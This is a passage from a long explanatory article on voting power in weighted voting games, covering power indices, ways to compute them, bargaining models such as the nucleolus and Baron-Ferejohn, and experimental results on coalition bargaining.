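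The limits are worst-case figures, and actual distances are often much smaller. In Example A, the Shapley-Shubik index is only 20 away from the weight shares. The limits require only the quota and the largest weight, so they work for a listed company whose small shareholders are unknown. But they fail if the company also has a few large shareholders. Kurz suggests calculating the large shareholders' power separately and dividing the remainder among the small ones by weight, but the accuracy of this method is still a conjecture.

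### What happens with random weights

One can also draw the weights at random and compare average power with average weight. This suits people, such as a company's founders, who write a voting rule before they know how many votes each person will hold. *Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games* (Boratyn, Kirsch and colleagues, 2019) treats every possible division of the weight as equally likely. The largest of n players then holds (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n)/n of the weight on average, which is 61 per cent for three players and about 5 per cent for 100.

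For three players, they calculate how often each type of game arises at each quota. Their probabilities give these averages:

| | Largest player | Middle player | Smallest player |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight share | 61.1 | 27.8 | 11.1 |
| Normalised Banzhaf index, simple majority | 83.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Quota of two thirds | 70.0 | 23.3 | 6.7 |
| Quota of three quarters | 60.2 | 34.0 | 5.8 |
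| Everyone must agree | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

Under simple majority, the largest player has more than half of the weight in three cases out of four and is then a dictator. In the other cases, any two players can win together, so all three have equal power. Either way, the middle player has no more power than the smallest. Raising the quota reduces the largest player's average power, which falls below its average weight near a quota of three quarters. At that quota, the other two players' average power is still far from their average weights.

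Simulations with six and nine players show the same pattern. Near a quota of one half, the largest player's share of power exceeds its share of weight at the expense of the others, while the smallest players stay fairly close to their weight shares until the quota becomes high. The quota that brings Banzhaf power closest to weight also falls as the number of players grows. Boratyn and colleagues show that the squared weight shares of n players add up to 2/(n + 1) on average. With this average, Słomczyński and Życzkowski's formula gives a quota of about 71 per cent for 10 players, 63 per cent for 27 and 57 per cent for 100.

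Artyom Jelnov and Yair Tauman proved in 2014 that, for the Shapley-Shubik index and weights drawn in the same way, the expected ratio of power to weight approaches 1 as the number of players grows. This fits Neyman's theorem, since random weights rarely produce a dominant member in a large group. The result is about averages, so a particular group can still contain a null player with votes.

### Counting coalitions by weight

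Weight shares are most useful when power is too hard to calculate, as it is in general. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra (2008), in *The Complexity of Power-Index Comparison*, classify the calculation of either index as #P-complete, which means that it is as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. They also prove that it is hard to decide which of two games gives a player more power, as an airline might need to do when choosing between two alliances.

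Checking every coalition is easy for small groups. The 27 members of the EU's Council can form about 134 million coalitions, which a computer can check in seconds, but 100 players can form more than 10³⁰. For large groups, the difficulty depends on the size of the weights. If the weights are small whole numbers, many coalitions have the same total weight, and a computer can count them together.

Example A, in the form [5; 3, 2, 1, 1, 1], shows how. To find A's power, multiply one factor for each other player. The factor for a player of weight w is 1 + x^w, where 1 stands for staying out and x^w for joining:

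(1 + x²)(1 + x)(1 + x)(1 + x) = 1 + 3x + 4x² + 4x³ + 3x⁴ + x⁵.

The exponents add as the weights do, so the term 4x² means that four coalitions of the other players have a weight of 2: B alone and the three pairs from C, D and E. A has a weight of 3, so it swings the 4 + 4 + 3 = 11 coalitions with weights of 2, 3 and 4, which matches the earlier count. Brams and Affuso used this method for the Banzhaf index in their 1976 paper on the paradox of new members.

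The Shapley-Shubik index also depends on the size of each coalition, so each factor becomes 1 + yx^w, where the exponent of y counts the members. The coefficients of x², x³ and x⁴ then add up to y + 6y² + 4y³, so A swings one coalition of one player, six of two and four of three. With five players, each of these coalitions has a weight of 1/20, 1/30 or 1/20 respectively, which gives A an index of 1/20 + 6/30 + 4/20 = 9/20.

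A computer stores such a product as a list of counts, one for each weight below the quota, and adds the players one at a time. If q is now the quota in votes, the best earlier methods took on the order of nq steps to find the Banzhaf indices of all n players and n²q steps for the Shapley-Shubik indices. Kakimura and Terai (2025), in *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series*, reduced these to n + q log q and nq log q. They multiply all the players' factors together once, using the fast Fourier transform, a quick way to multiply long polynomials. Then, for each distinct weight w, they divide out the factor of one player with that weight, which takes about q/w steps.

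With 1,000 players and a quota of a million votes, the number of steps falls from about a billion to 20 million for the Banzhaf index, and from a trillion to 20 billion for the Shapley-Shubik index. These figures leave out constant factors and the extra work of handling counts that can have hundreds of digits. Even so, exact indices can be computed for almost any parliament or council, so computing time is rarely a good reason to use weight shares there.

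### Sampling

If the weights are long numbers, one can estimate the indices from a random sample. For the Banzhaf index, *Approximation of Banzhaf indices and its application to voting games* (Acharya, Mukherjee and Sahoo, 2018) describes a method that draws random coalitions containing the player and records how often removing the player turns a winning coalition into a losing one. For the Shapley-Shubik index, one draws random orders of the players and records how often the player is pivotal. In 1960, Irwin Mann and Lloyd Shapley used sampling to estimate the power of the states in the US Electoral College, and two years later they calculated it exactly.

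With about 18,400 random draws, the estimate of one player's index has at least a 95 per cent chance of being within one percentage point of the true value, however many players there are. This is accurate enough for a player with 30 per cent of the power but not for one with 0.1 per cent. Estimating a Shapley-Shubik index of 0.1 per cent with a typical error of a tenth of its value takes about 100,000 random orders. A sample also cannot reliably distinguish a null player from one with a tiny amount of power.

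Sampling is least efficient for groups with many small members, where the weight share is usually a good estimate of the Shapley-Shubik index and takes almost no computation. Sampling is most useful for groups with a few large members, where the weight share can be badly wrong. Neither exact counting nor sampling helps if the weights are unknown. For the scattered small shareholders of a listed company, an estimate based on the largest holding and the quota may be the only one available.

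## What does bargaining theory say each player will get?

The Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf indices come from counting orders or coalitions. Bargaining theory instead works out which divisions players would agree to when they make offers and accept an offer if they expect to do no better by refusing it. In Example A, the game [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15] with 100 to divide, its main answer is 37.5 for A, 25 for B and 12.5 for each of the others. This division matches neither index, nor the weight shares of 35, 20 and 15.

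### Influence or a share of a prize

Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, distinguish influence (I-power) from an expected share of a prize (P-power). They class the Banzhaf index as a measure of influence because it involves no payments. The index makes sense even if the ballot is secret, when members could not check whether the others had kept a deal. They class the Shapley-Shubik index as a measure of prize shares because Shapley defined his value for games with a sum to divide.

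James Coleman had made the same distinction in 1971. He argued that a group usually has to decide whether to act at all, and that the action itself determines who benefits, so the winners cannot divide the gains as they like. Few people took this up. Even Felsenthal and Machover still held in 1995 that the Shapley-Shubik index was the only reasonable index of voting power. They reversed their position three years later when, with William Zwicker, they named the two kinds of power.

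Even if the Shapley-Shubik index is meant to measure prize shares, players need not get those shares. Felsenthal and Machover do not find the random orders convincing as a model of how coalitions form, and they point out that Shapley and Shubik called the orders "just a convenient conceptual device". They think only the axioms can justify the index. But the axioms are conditions a division should satisfy, and bargainers do not have to respect them.

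A more specific objection is that both indices ignore how much a coalition's members expect in total. Suppose that everyone in Example A expects to get their Shapley-Shubik share, which is 45 for A, 20 for B and 11⅔ for each of the others. Then the members of AB expect 65 in total, A and two small players expect 68⅓, and the members of BCDE expect only 55. Anyone putting together a majority would choose BCDE, so A would be left out and would have to ask for less. The weight shares have the opposite problem. With 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15, the members of AB expect 55 and those of every other minimal winning coalition expect 65, so C, D and E would have to ask for less. *Legislative Bargaining Under Weighted Voting* (Snyder, Ting and Ansolabehere, 2001) makes the same point more generally. Under competition, coalitions whose members expect more in total should form rarely or never, and those whose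 members expect less should form often.

### Divisions that no coalition can improve on

The core is the set of divisions that no coalition can improve on by itself. In a simple game, every winning coalition must therefore receive the whole 100, because otherwise its members could leave and share 100 among themselves.

In Example B, the game [51; 50, 49, 1], A and B must receive 100 between them, and so must A and C. The only division that meets both conditions gives A all 100, because B and C compete to join A. If B asks A for 10, C can offer to join for 5, B can then offer to join for 2, and so on. B and C could avoid this by agreeing to act as one, since A cannot win without at least one of them. The core does not reflect this option, because B and C get nothing without A.

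The same reasoning applies to every simple game. A player without a veto is missing from some winning coalition. That coalition must receive the whole 100, so the player gets nothing. If there are veto players, the core consists of all the ways of splitting 100 among them. If there are none, everyone would have to get nothing, which is impossible, so the core is empty. This happens in Example A, where BCDE wins without A, AB wins without C, D or E, and ACD wins without B.

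The nucleolus, which David Schmeidler introduced in 1969, gives an answer even when the core is empty. A coalition's complaint is its worth minus what its members receive, and the nucleolus minimizes the greatest complaint, then the next greatest, and so on. If the core is not empty, the nucleolus lies in it and treats all veto players equally, so it also gives A everything in Example B.

In Example A, the nucleolus is 37.5, 25, 12.5, 12.5 and 12.5, or 3/8, 2/8, 1/8, 1/8 and 1/8 of the gain. These are the weight shares of the representation [5; 3, 2, 1, 1, 1]. Each of the five minimal winning coalitions receives 62.5 and has a complaint of 37.5. No other division does as well. Suppose one of the five coalitions is picked at random: AB with probability 1/4, BCDE with probability 3/8, and ACD, ACE and ADE with probability 1/8 each. Every player is in the chosen coalition with probability 5/8,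 so under any division the coalition receives 62.5 on average. At least one of the five must therefore receive 62.5 or less, which makes the greatest complaint at least 37.5. It is exactly 37.5 only if all five receive 62.5, and this is the only division that gives them that.

It is exactly 37.5 only if all five coalitions receive 62.5. That requires C, D and E to get the same amount, c. Then A gets 62.5 − 2c, B gets 62.5 − 3c, and A and B together get 62.5, so c = 12.5.

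Montero (2004), in *On the Nucleolus as a Power Index*, interprets the nucleolus as a set of competitive prices. If each player charges its nucleolus share to join a coalition, the cheapest winning coalitions can form with probabilities such that every player with a positive price is included equally often. At other prices, some players would be in greater demand and could charge more.

A player's nucleolus share and Shapley-Shubik share can move in opposite directions when the player gains a veto. Montero describes an example by Felsenthal and Machover in which five players have 5, 3, 1, 1 and 1 votes and the quota rises from 6 to 8. The largest player gains a veto because the other four can no longer win without it. Its nucleolus share rises from 42.9% to 100%, but its Shapley-Shubik share falls from 60% to 55% because the player with 3 votes becomes more useful.

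The nucleolus can also give nothing to a player who is not a null player. In [5; 3, 2, 2, 1] the minimal winning coalitions are the first player with either of the players who have 2 votes, and the three smaller players together. The nucleolus gives 33⅓ to each of the first three players and nothing to the fourth. The fourth player needs both players with 2 votes, while each of them can also win with the first player. A zero would be absurd as a measure of the fourth player's influence, but it is less strange as a payoff to someone who depends entirely on partners with alternatives.

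### Bargaining with a random proposer

The core and the nucleolus describe divisions, but not how players reach them. The political scientists David Baron and John Ferejohn published a bargaining procedure in 1989 that has since become the standard model of how legislatures divide money:

1. A random draw picks one player to propose a division.
2. All players vote on the proposal.
3. If the players in favour form a winning coalition, everyone gets what the proposal gives them and the game ends.
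4. If not, a new draw picks a proposer and the procedure starts again.

If delay does not reduce payoffs and players ignore what happened in earlier rounds, a player who turns down an offer is back where it started. It therefore accepts any offer of at least its expected payoff from the game as a whole. Among the groups of partners that would let it win, the proposer chooses the one with the smallest total expected payoff. It offers each partner that partner's expected payoff, offers nothing to the other players and keeps what is left.

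In Example A, let the chances of being the proposer be 3/8, 2/8, 1/8, 1/8 and 1/8, in proportion to the weights w_i in [5; 3, 2, 1, 1, 1]. Suppose also that each player expects w_i/8 of the gain. Every minimal winning coalition has a total weight of exactly 5, so player i needs partners with a weight of 5 − w_i and pays them (5 − w_i)/8. It keeps

1 − (5 − w_i)/8 = (3 + w_i)/8,

and each partner j gets w_j/8. Since all the minimal winning coalitions cost the same, proposers have no reason to prefer one to another and can choose at random. Let A choose B with probability 2/5 and each pair of small players with probability 1/5. B chooses A with probability 2/5 and the three small players with probability 3/5. A small player chooses A and one other small player with probability 2/5, picking either one equally often, and otherwise chooses B and both other small players.

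| Player | Chance of proposing | Keeps as proposer | Chance of being a partner | Gets as a partner | Expected payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 37.5% | 75 | 25% | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| B | 25% | 62.5 | 37.5% | 25 | 25 |
| C, D and E, each | 12.5% | 50 | 50% | 12.5 | 12.5 |

The expected payoffs in the last column equal the prices the players assumed, so the strategies are an equilibrium. Every player is in the winning coalition 62.5 per cent of the time, as in the nucleolus argument. A proposes most often but gets the fewest invitations.

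The payoffs are proportional to 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1 only on average. If A proposes to B, A gets 75 and B gets 25. If B proposes to A, B gets 62.5 and A gets 37.5. Critics such as the economist Joseph Harrington have objected that the model gives the proposer too large an advantage, and Montero reports that a small change to the rules can remove it. Drouvelis, Montero and Sefton (2009) note in *Gaining Power through Enlargement* that the game has many other equilibria if players are not required to ignore the past.

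In Example B the procedure leads to the core. Let A's expected payoff be y and let B and C expect z each. When A proposes, it buys B or C and keeps 100 − z. When B or C proposes, it has to pay A its price, y. If A proposes with probability p, then

y = p(100 − z) + (1 − p)y,

which gives y = 100 − z unless p is zero. But the three expected payoffs add up to 100, so y = 100 − 2z, and z must be 0. A gets everything even if it is the proposer in only one round out of a hundred, because it can wait.

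With a deadline, A's advantage grows with the number of rounds left. Drouvelis and colleagues study [5; 3, 2, 2], the same game as Example B, with 120 points to divide, equal chances of proposing and at most 20 rounds. In the last round the proposer takes everything, so each player expects 40. In the round before, the veto player keeps 80 if it proposes and gets 40 if another player does, so it expects 53⅓ and the others expect 33⅓ each. Repeating the calculation back to the first round gives 118 for the veto player and 1 for each of the others.

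### How general is the result?

Montero (2006), in *Noncooperative foundations of the nucleolus in majority games*, proved that the match in Example A holds in every simple game in which two separate coalitions cannot both win. If the chances of proposing equal the nucleolus, then so do the expected payoffs. Montero calls a measure with this property self-confirming. Neither the Shapley-Shubik index nor the Banzhaf index is self-confirming.

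Self-confirmation is weaker evidence for the nucleolus than it may seem, because the model already uses the nucleolus to set each player's chance of proposing. A better test is whether expected payoffs still equal the nucleolus when those chances are different. The table shows the expected payoffs for Example A under four sets of chances.

| Chances of proposing, per cent (A; B; C, D and E each) | A | B | C, D and E, each |
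| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 37.5; 25; 12.5 | 37.5 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 35; 20; 15 | 37.5 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 20; 20; 20 | 36.2 | 22.4 | 13.8 |
| 56.25; 0; 14.6 | 45 | 20 | 11⅔ |

If the players propose in proportion to their original weights of 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15, they still expect their nucleolus shares. The small players propose more often than in the first row, but others invite them less often, which cancels out the gain. Equal chances of proposing change the result only slightly. The players expect the Shapley-Shubik shares only if A proposes more than half the time and B never proposes. Montero finds the same contrast in [3; 2, 1, 1, 1]. The largest player expects its nucleolus share of 40 whenever its chance of proposing is at most one half, but it expects its Shapley-Shubik share of 50 only if that chance is exactly 60 per cent. In Example B, no combination of proposal chances gives the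 Shapley-Shubik shares.

The nucleolus is not always so robust. In [5; 3, 2, 2, 1], it gives the fourth player nothing, and bargaining leads to that division only if the fourth player never proposes. Drouvelis and colleagues calculate that the fourth player's expected share is about 12 per cent of the gain when all players are equally likely to propose and there are 20 rounds.

Snyder, Ting and Ansolabehere (2005), in *Legislative Bargaining under Weighted Voting*, found that each player's expected payoff is generally proportional to its weight. Their argument resembles the economics of substitutes. If a player with two votes cost 25 and players with one vote cost 10, proposers would always buy two single votes for 20, and the price of the player with two votes would fall. In their 2001 version, each of n players is a block of many tiny members, and a proposer can buy part of a block. The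 smallest block has a weight of 1, and all blocks are equally likely to propose. Payoffs are then exactly proportional to weight if

total weight − quota ≤ n − 1.

Under simple majority, the average weight can therefore be at most slightly less than twice the smallest. If the condition fails, the lightest players get more than their weight share, because an equal chance to propose gives them more than their votes would. Choosing proposers with probability proportional to weight makes a proportional equilibrium possible again.

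Example A satisfies the condition, since 8 − 5 = 3 is less than 4, yet with equal chances A gets 36.2, B gets 22.4, and C, D and E get 13.8 each, instead of 37.5, 25 and 12.5. This is because real players cannot sell part of their weight. Snyder and colleagues conjectured that their results also hold when players cannot split their weight, and checked this for games with four to six players in which one side always wins when the players split into two camps. Example A is not such a game, since AC and BDE both lose.

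In [4; 3, 1, 1, 1, 1], one of the games checked, the largest player has a Shapley-Shubik share of 60% and a normalised Banzhaf share of 63.6%, but its expected payoff is 3/7 of the gain, or 42.9%. If it asked for 60%, the four small players could form a majority without it while asking for 40% in total.

The lightest players' advantage is easiest to see in the Council of Ministers of 1958, where Luxembourg was a null player. The game is equivalent to [6; 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0], and Snyder and colleagues assume that all six countries are equally likely to propose. Suppose the proposer must give its partners t for each unit of their weight. When Luxembourg proposes, it needs partners with six units and keeps 100 − 6t. It gets nothing when another country proposes, so its expected payoff is a sixth of that amount. The other five countries have eight units in total and expect 8t together. All the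 expected payoffs must add up to 100, so t is about 11.9. Each large country then expects 23.8, Belgium and the Netherlands 11.9 each, and Luxembourg 4.8.

These payoffs are close to the countries' shares of the votes, which were 23.5, 11.8 and 5.9 per cent. But Luxembourg's payoff comes entirely from its turn as proposer. Under the rule that made Luxembourg a null player, the European Commission made the proposals, so the calculation does not show that Luxembourg's vote was worth anything.

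### Proportional to which weights?

Bargaining theory can therefore support dividing a gain by weight, at least on average, but only by weights that reflect the game. In the council [51; 48, 37, 15], for example, any two members win, so the relevant weights are 1, 1 and 1, and the nucleolus gives each member 33⅓. Suppose even that the members propose in proportion to their votes, so that the largest proposes 48 per cent of the time and the smallest 15 per cent.

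In each round the proposer offers one partner 33⅓ and keeps 66⅔. The largest member gets an average of 32 from its own proposals, so it needs to be a partner in 4 per cent of the rounds to reach 33⅓. The smallest gets an average of 10 from its own proposals and is a partner in 70 per cent of the rounds. If the largest member expected more than a third, the other two would stop inviting it, and its expected payoff would fall again. The members' 48, 37 and 15 votes affect how often each one proposes or is invited, but not its average payoff.

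Ansolabehere, Snyder and colleagues (2005), in *Voting Weights and Formateur Advantages in the Formation of Coalition Governments*, note that bargaining models almost always state their predictions in minimal integer weights, the smallest whole numbers that represent the game. To test the models on actual governments, they first had to calculate these weights for every party in parliament. Napel points out that games with more than seven players can have more than one smallest representation. Minimal weights also differ from the nucleolus in some games, such as Example B, where the weights are 2, 1 and 1 but the nucleolus gives A everything.

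The two agree more reliably in games where exactly one side wins whenever the players split into two camps, such as the council of 48, 37 and 15. Bezalel Peleg proved in 1968 that in such weighted games the nucleolus is a set of weights that represents the game. Montero also mentions Peter Sudhölter's modified nucleolus, a variant that represents every weighted game. It accounts for what players can block as well as what they can win, and it gives 50, 25 and 25 in Example B.

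In large groups, the choice of weights matters less. *The Nucleolus of Large Majority Games* states that if two players meet a regularity condition, the ratio of their nucleolus shares approaches the ratio of their weights as the largest player's share of the total weight shrinks towards zero.

The connection between the nucleolus and prices also appears outside the Baron-Ferejohn model. In a 1978 model by Peyton Young, two lobbyists with different budgets compete to buy the players' votes, and the players' earnings can equal the nucleolus. In Massimo Morelli's 1999 model, players take turns stating how much they demand for joining a coalition. Montero judges that this model's results for simple games are closer to the nucleolus than to the Shapley value.

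### Bargaining that leads to the Shapley value

Some bargaining models produce the Shapley value, but they need assumptions that majority voting usually violates. Faruk Gul's 1989 model, which Montero considers the most natural of them, requires that any two players increase their combined Shapley value by merging into one. This condition fails in a group of three where all must agree, because two players lose by merging. Eyal Winter's 1994 model requires that a player adds at least as much to a large coalition as to a smaller one inside it. The council of three violates this condition because a member adds 100 by joining one other member but nothing by joining both.

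Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proposed a model in 1996 that works for simple games. A random player proposes a division, which takes effect only if everyone still in the game accepts it. If anyone refuses, there is a chance that the proposer drops out for good and the rest continue. In Example B, if B or C drops out, A shares 100 equally with the remaining player. If A drops out, B and C can win nothing. A's expected payoff is the average of the 100 that the group would lose if A left, the 50 that A would get if B left and the 50 that A would get if C left. That average is 66⅔, A's Shapley value.

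The model depends on unanimity. In Example B, A and B have the votes to take the 100 and leave C out, but under the procedure they cannot do so until C has dropped out. Montero finds it paradoxical that the Shapley value, which is usually interpreted as an average over many possible coalitions, requires a procedure in which everyone must agree. The nucleolus, whose definition divides the gain among all the players, results from a procedure in which majorities exclude the others. Hart and Mas-Colell's model is more plausible for business partners who must all sign a contract and for whom the voting rule matters only if talks break down.

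### When strength puts partners off

All these models assume that players settle the division when they form the coalition, but parties often form a government first and argue about the budget later. *Too Big to Prevail* (Ke, Morath and colleagues, 2021) studies this later division with one strong player and three weak ones.

Suppose that three weak players have 2 votes each and the strong player has either 3 or 5. In both cases the strong player wins with any one weak player, and the three weak players win together. The game is therefore the same, and the strong player's Shapley-Shubik share is 50 percent. If the players agree on the division while forming the coalition, the two extra votes should make no difference.

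Suppose that the winning coalition divides the 100 by a second vote, which needs more than two thirds of the coalition's own votes. Ke and colleagues assume that players expect their Shapley values in this second game. If the strong player has 3 votes, its coalition with one weak player has 5. Neither can pass a division alone, so each expects 50. A weak player prefers this to the 33⅓ it would get in a coalition of the three weak players. If the strong player has 5 votes, the same coalition has 7, and the strong player can pass any division alone. Its weak partner would expect nothing, so the weak players do better in a coalition of all three.

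The strong player thus expects half of the gain with 3 votes and nothing with 5, because it can't commit to sharing. Ke and colleagues tested this in an experiment and found the same tendency, though less extreme. The number of votes matters here, even though it doesn't change which coalitions win at the start, because the winners use the same votes again to divide the gain.

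## What do people get when they bargain in the laboratory?

In a bargaining experiment, researchers choose the votes, the quota and the procedure, and subjects keep the money they win. The average earnings in each role show what that role is worth in practice. Most subjects in this section were students who played ten or more games with changing partners, so they had little chance to build a reputation. Their first games often went very differently from their last.

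### Equal power, unequal votes

According to most bargaining theory, extra votes that do not change which coalitions win should not change what anyone earns. Maaser, Paetzel and Traub (2019), in *Power illusion in coalitional bargaining*, tested this with groups of five who divided 150 tokens by the Baron-Ferejohn procedure, in which a randomly drawn player proposes a division and the players vote on it. In one version, each player had one vote and a proposal needed three. In another, the players had 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5 votes and a proposal needed 18. Any three of them have at least 18 votes and any two have at most 17, so the same coalitions win in both versions. Division by weight would give 38.6 tokens to the player with 9 votes and 21.4 to the player with 5. Both power indices and the nucleolus give everyone 30.

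Beginners with more votes earned more. They claimed more when they proposed, and others offered them more. Each extra vote brought a player who was voting on someone else's proposal about 1.6 to 2.5 more tokens. These effects became small or disappeared with experience. Subjects learned more slowly when the game looked more complicated, and faster when they had a ten-minute break after the tenth of their 20 games.

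One effect reversed in the last ten games, when each extra vote lowered a non-proposer's earnings by about 1.9 to 2.5 tokens because proposers turned away from players with many votes. Proposers may have expected such players to ask for more. Throughout, being the proposer was worth less than predicted. In the model, a proposer pays two partners 30 tokens each and keeps 90, but proposers earned only about 42 on average.

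The three economists later compared the women and men among the 200 subjects who had played these two versions. Women claimed less as proposers and tried to form larger coalitions. In the last ten games with unequal votes, male proposers earned 44.5 tokens on average and female proposers 40.2. Men and women earned about the same when someone else proposed, and the unequal votes did not significantly widen the gap between them.

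### A veto player and a fourth member

Two experiments at the University of Nottingham used the three games that illustrated the paradox of new members earlier. In two of the games, a strong player with 3 votes faces two weak players with 2 votes each, and the strong player has a veto in only one of them. In the third game, a new member with 1 vote joins these players.

In *Enlargement and the Balance of Power*, Montero, Sefton and Zhang (2005) had 160 students divide 120 points. Anyone could make or change a proposal at any time, and the first proposal with enough votes took effect. Drouvelis and colleagues ran the same games with 160 students under the Baron-Ferejohn rules, with each player equally likely to propose. The table gives the strong player's share of the points, in per cent, with earnings averaged over the last four of ten games.

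| Game | Weight share | Shapley-Shubik index | Normalised Banzhaf index | Nucleolus | Earned with free offers | Earned with a random proposer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Veto, [5; 3, 2, 2] | 42.9 | 66.7 | 60.0 | 100 | 75.9 | 65.6 |
| Symmetric, [4; 3, 2, 2] | 42.9 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 39.3 | 34.0 |
| Enlarged, [5; 3, 2, 2, 1] | 37.5 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 57.4 | 42.5 |

The veto game is the same as Example B. With free offers, the strong player earned 67.2 per cent over all ten games, almost exactly its Shapley value. But it earned much less in the early games than in the later ones, when the weak players competed harder to be its partner. In two-player coalitions, the strong player took 77 of the 120 points in the first game and 98 in the last. Its earnings moved past the Shapley value towards the core, which gives it everything, but stayed well short of the core.

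When the proposer was chosen at random, weak players often rejected offers that theory predicts they would accept. In equilibrium, a weak player should accept 2 points in the first round, but in the last four games weak players accepted only 42 per cent of offers of 40 points.

In the symmetric game, the third vote added little to the strong player's earnings. With free offers, 80 per cent of the two-player coalitions split the points 60 to 60, whereas Gamson's law predicts 72 to 48 when the strong player joins a weak one. The strong player earned slightly more than a third of the points, but in the last four games the difference from the weak players was not statistically significant. The order of the players on the screen may have mattered more. The second and third players had identical votes, but the second joined more than twice as many of the coalitions that split 60 to 60.

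The enlarged game is the hardest for the theories to explain. With free offers, the strong player earned 57.4 per cent, well above every prediction. The other three can win without the strong player, but they did so in only one of the last 64 games, probably because three people are harder to bring together than two. Even so, that option reduced what the strong player took in a two-player coalition to about 69 points, far fewer than in the veto game, where the weak players had no such option. With a random proposer, the three smaller players won together more often, in 12 per cent of all games, and the strong player's earnings came close to both power indices.

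Both experiments confirmed the paradox of new members. The weak players earned more in the enlarged game than in the veto game, and the strong player earned more than in the symmetric game. Both results are the opposite of what weight shares predict. With free offers, the strong player earned more because it got a larger part of what its coalition won. With a random proposer, it got about the same part but earned more because it belonged to 85 per cent of the minimal winning coalitions instead of 63 per cent.

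Equal splits were most common in the first game. In each experiment, 17 of the 48 groups divided the points equally among all their members in that game, but only 2 did so in the last.

### Gamson's law with three players

Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli (2004), in *Gamson's Law versus Non-Cooperative Bargaining Theory*, compared Gamson's law with two bargaining models in games where any two of three players win. They first reviewed their earlier experiment, published as *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol, and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining* (2005), in which the players divided $30 by the Baron-Ferejohn procedure. The three players had 33 votes each in one version and 45, 45 and 9 in another. When a player with 45 votes joins the player with 9, Gamson's law gives them $25 and $5.

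The results were far from this. With equal votes, proposers took about 55 per cent in two-player coalitions, and proposers with 45 votes took about the same. They also gave a partner with 9 votes about as much as a partner with 45, except among beginners in two-player coalitions.

Votes did affect who was chosen as a partner. When the chance of proposing was proportional to votes, experienced subjects included the 9-vote player 77 per cent of the time and a 45-vote player 47 per cent. This agrees with the Baron-Ferejohn model, in which players who seldom propose are invited more often. When all players were equally likely to propose, the rates were 61 and 45 per cent, and the difference was not statistically significant. Gamson's law predicts that a player with 45 votes always chooses the 9-vote player, because that partner would receive the smallest share.

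In the new experiment, groups of three divided $50 by the procedure of Massimo Morelli's model, in which players state their demands in turn. Two players can make a deal if their demands total no more than $50, and the model predicts that they will get $25 each, however many votes they have. The players had either one vote each or 2, 2 and 1 votes. In the second case, Gamson's law predicts that a player with 2 votes who makes a deal with the player with one vote will get about $33, leaving $17 for the other.

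Fréchette and colleagues used two methods to pay subjects who had unequal numbers of votes. Some kept everything they won. Others received their winnings divided by their number of votes, as if they had to share with the other members of their party. Under the second method, a player who wants equal pay for every voter should favour the division that Gamson's law predicts.

When subjects kept everything, the player with one vote earned as much as the others. When they received only a share per vote, the one-vote player in a two-player coalition got about 42 per cent at first and closer to half with experience. Among beginners, 55 per cent of the one-vote players in such coalitions got a share closer to the one Gamson's law predicts than to an equal split. The figure fell to 27 per cent for experienced subjects and to zero in their last five games. A concern for equality between voters therefore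 moved shares closer to proportionality with votes, but it faded as the one-vote player learned how much the others needed that vote.

The same experiment also exposed a weakness in the usual statistical test of Gamson's law. Political scientists fit a line relating each party's share of the ministries to its share of the coalition's seats. The line has a constant of 0 and a slope of 1 if Gamson's law holds exactly, and a constant of ½ and a slope of 0 if partners always split equally. When Fréchette and colleagues fitted this line to their data, the slope was more than twice the constant, as if the votes had largely determined the shares.

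Gamson's law also predicts that the proposer chooses the cheapest partner, so they then counted a player's votes only if the law predicted that the player would be in the coalition. The constant was now twice the slope. In the last three games of experienced subjects, the data were consistent with an equal split. The earlier, looser test had favoured the law partly because that test easily accommodates coalitions of all three players, which should not form under the law.

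### Choosing partners before dividing the gain

In these experiments, subjects agreed on their partners and the division at the same time. Kamm and Siegenthaler (2022), in *Commitment timing in coalitional bargaining*, tested whether it matters if partners can commit to each other before agreeing on the division. They recruited 432 students at the University of Valencia, each representing one vote. Groups had either five people, in parties of 2, 2 and 1, or seven, in parties of 3, 2, 1 and 1. One randomly chosen member bargained for each party while the others watched, and the party's members shared its winnings equally. Each group had 100 points to divide, and a division needed a majority of the votes.

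In all versions, representatives could make offers during the first minute but could not accept them until it was over. The versions differed in when a majority could bind itself to form a coalition without yet deciding on the shares:

- never;
- only after the first minute, when representatives could also accept a division;
- from the start, before anyone could accept a division.

Once a coalition had bound itself, the other parties could only watch.

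Kamm and Siegenthaler compared the results with two benchmarks. The proportional benchmark, Gamson's law, divides the gain by party size, so every person in the winning coalition gets the same amount. The pivotality benchmark assigns each party a share so that the shares in every minimal winning coalition add up to the whole gain. With parties of 2, 2 and 1, any two parties win, so the pivotality split between two partners is 50 to 50, whereas the proportional split between a party of 2 and the party of 1 is 67 to 33. With parties of 3, 2, 1 and 1, the largest party wins with any other, and the other three win together, so the largest party's pivotality share is 67 and each of the others' is 33. If the party of 3 joins a party of 1, the proportional split is 75 to 25.

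Each benchmark's estimated influence on the proposers' shares is below. The distances are the typical gaps, in points, between the actual and predicted shares.

| When partners could commit | Influence of proportionality, per cent | Influence of pivotality, per cent | Median distance from proportional shares | Median distance from pivotality shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 37 | 54 | 9.0 | 7.5 |
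| Only when they could also agree on shares | 37 | 51 | 8.1 | 6.6 |
| Before they could agree on shares | 69 | 19 | 2.3 | 10.7 |

Early commitment clearly moved the shares closer to being proportional to votes. The results under the first two rules are less clear, because the difference between the influence of pivotality and that of proportionality is mostly not statistically significant. Shares under those rules were about equally close to both benchmarks, partly because all parties received something in about a fifth of the negotiations.

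The party of one shows why early commitment matters. Suppose it is negotiating with a party of two that asks for 67. Before anyone has committed, the party of one can turn to the other party of two, which would rather accept 50 than risk getting nothing. This threat pushes the split towards 50 to 50. Once two parties have committed, the third can no longer make or accept offers, so the threat disappears.

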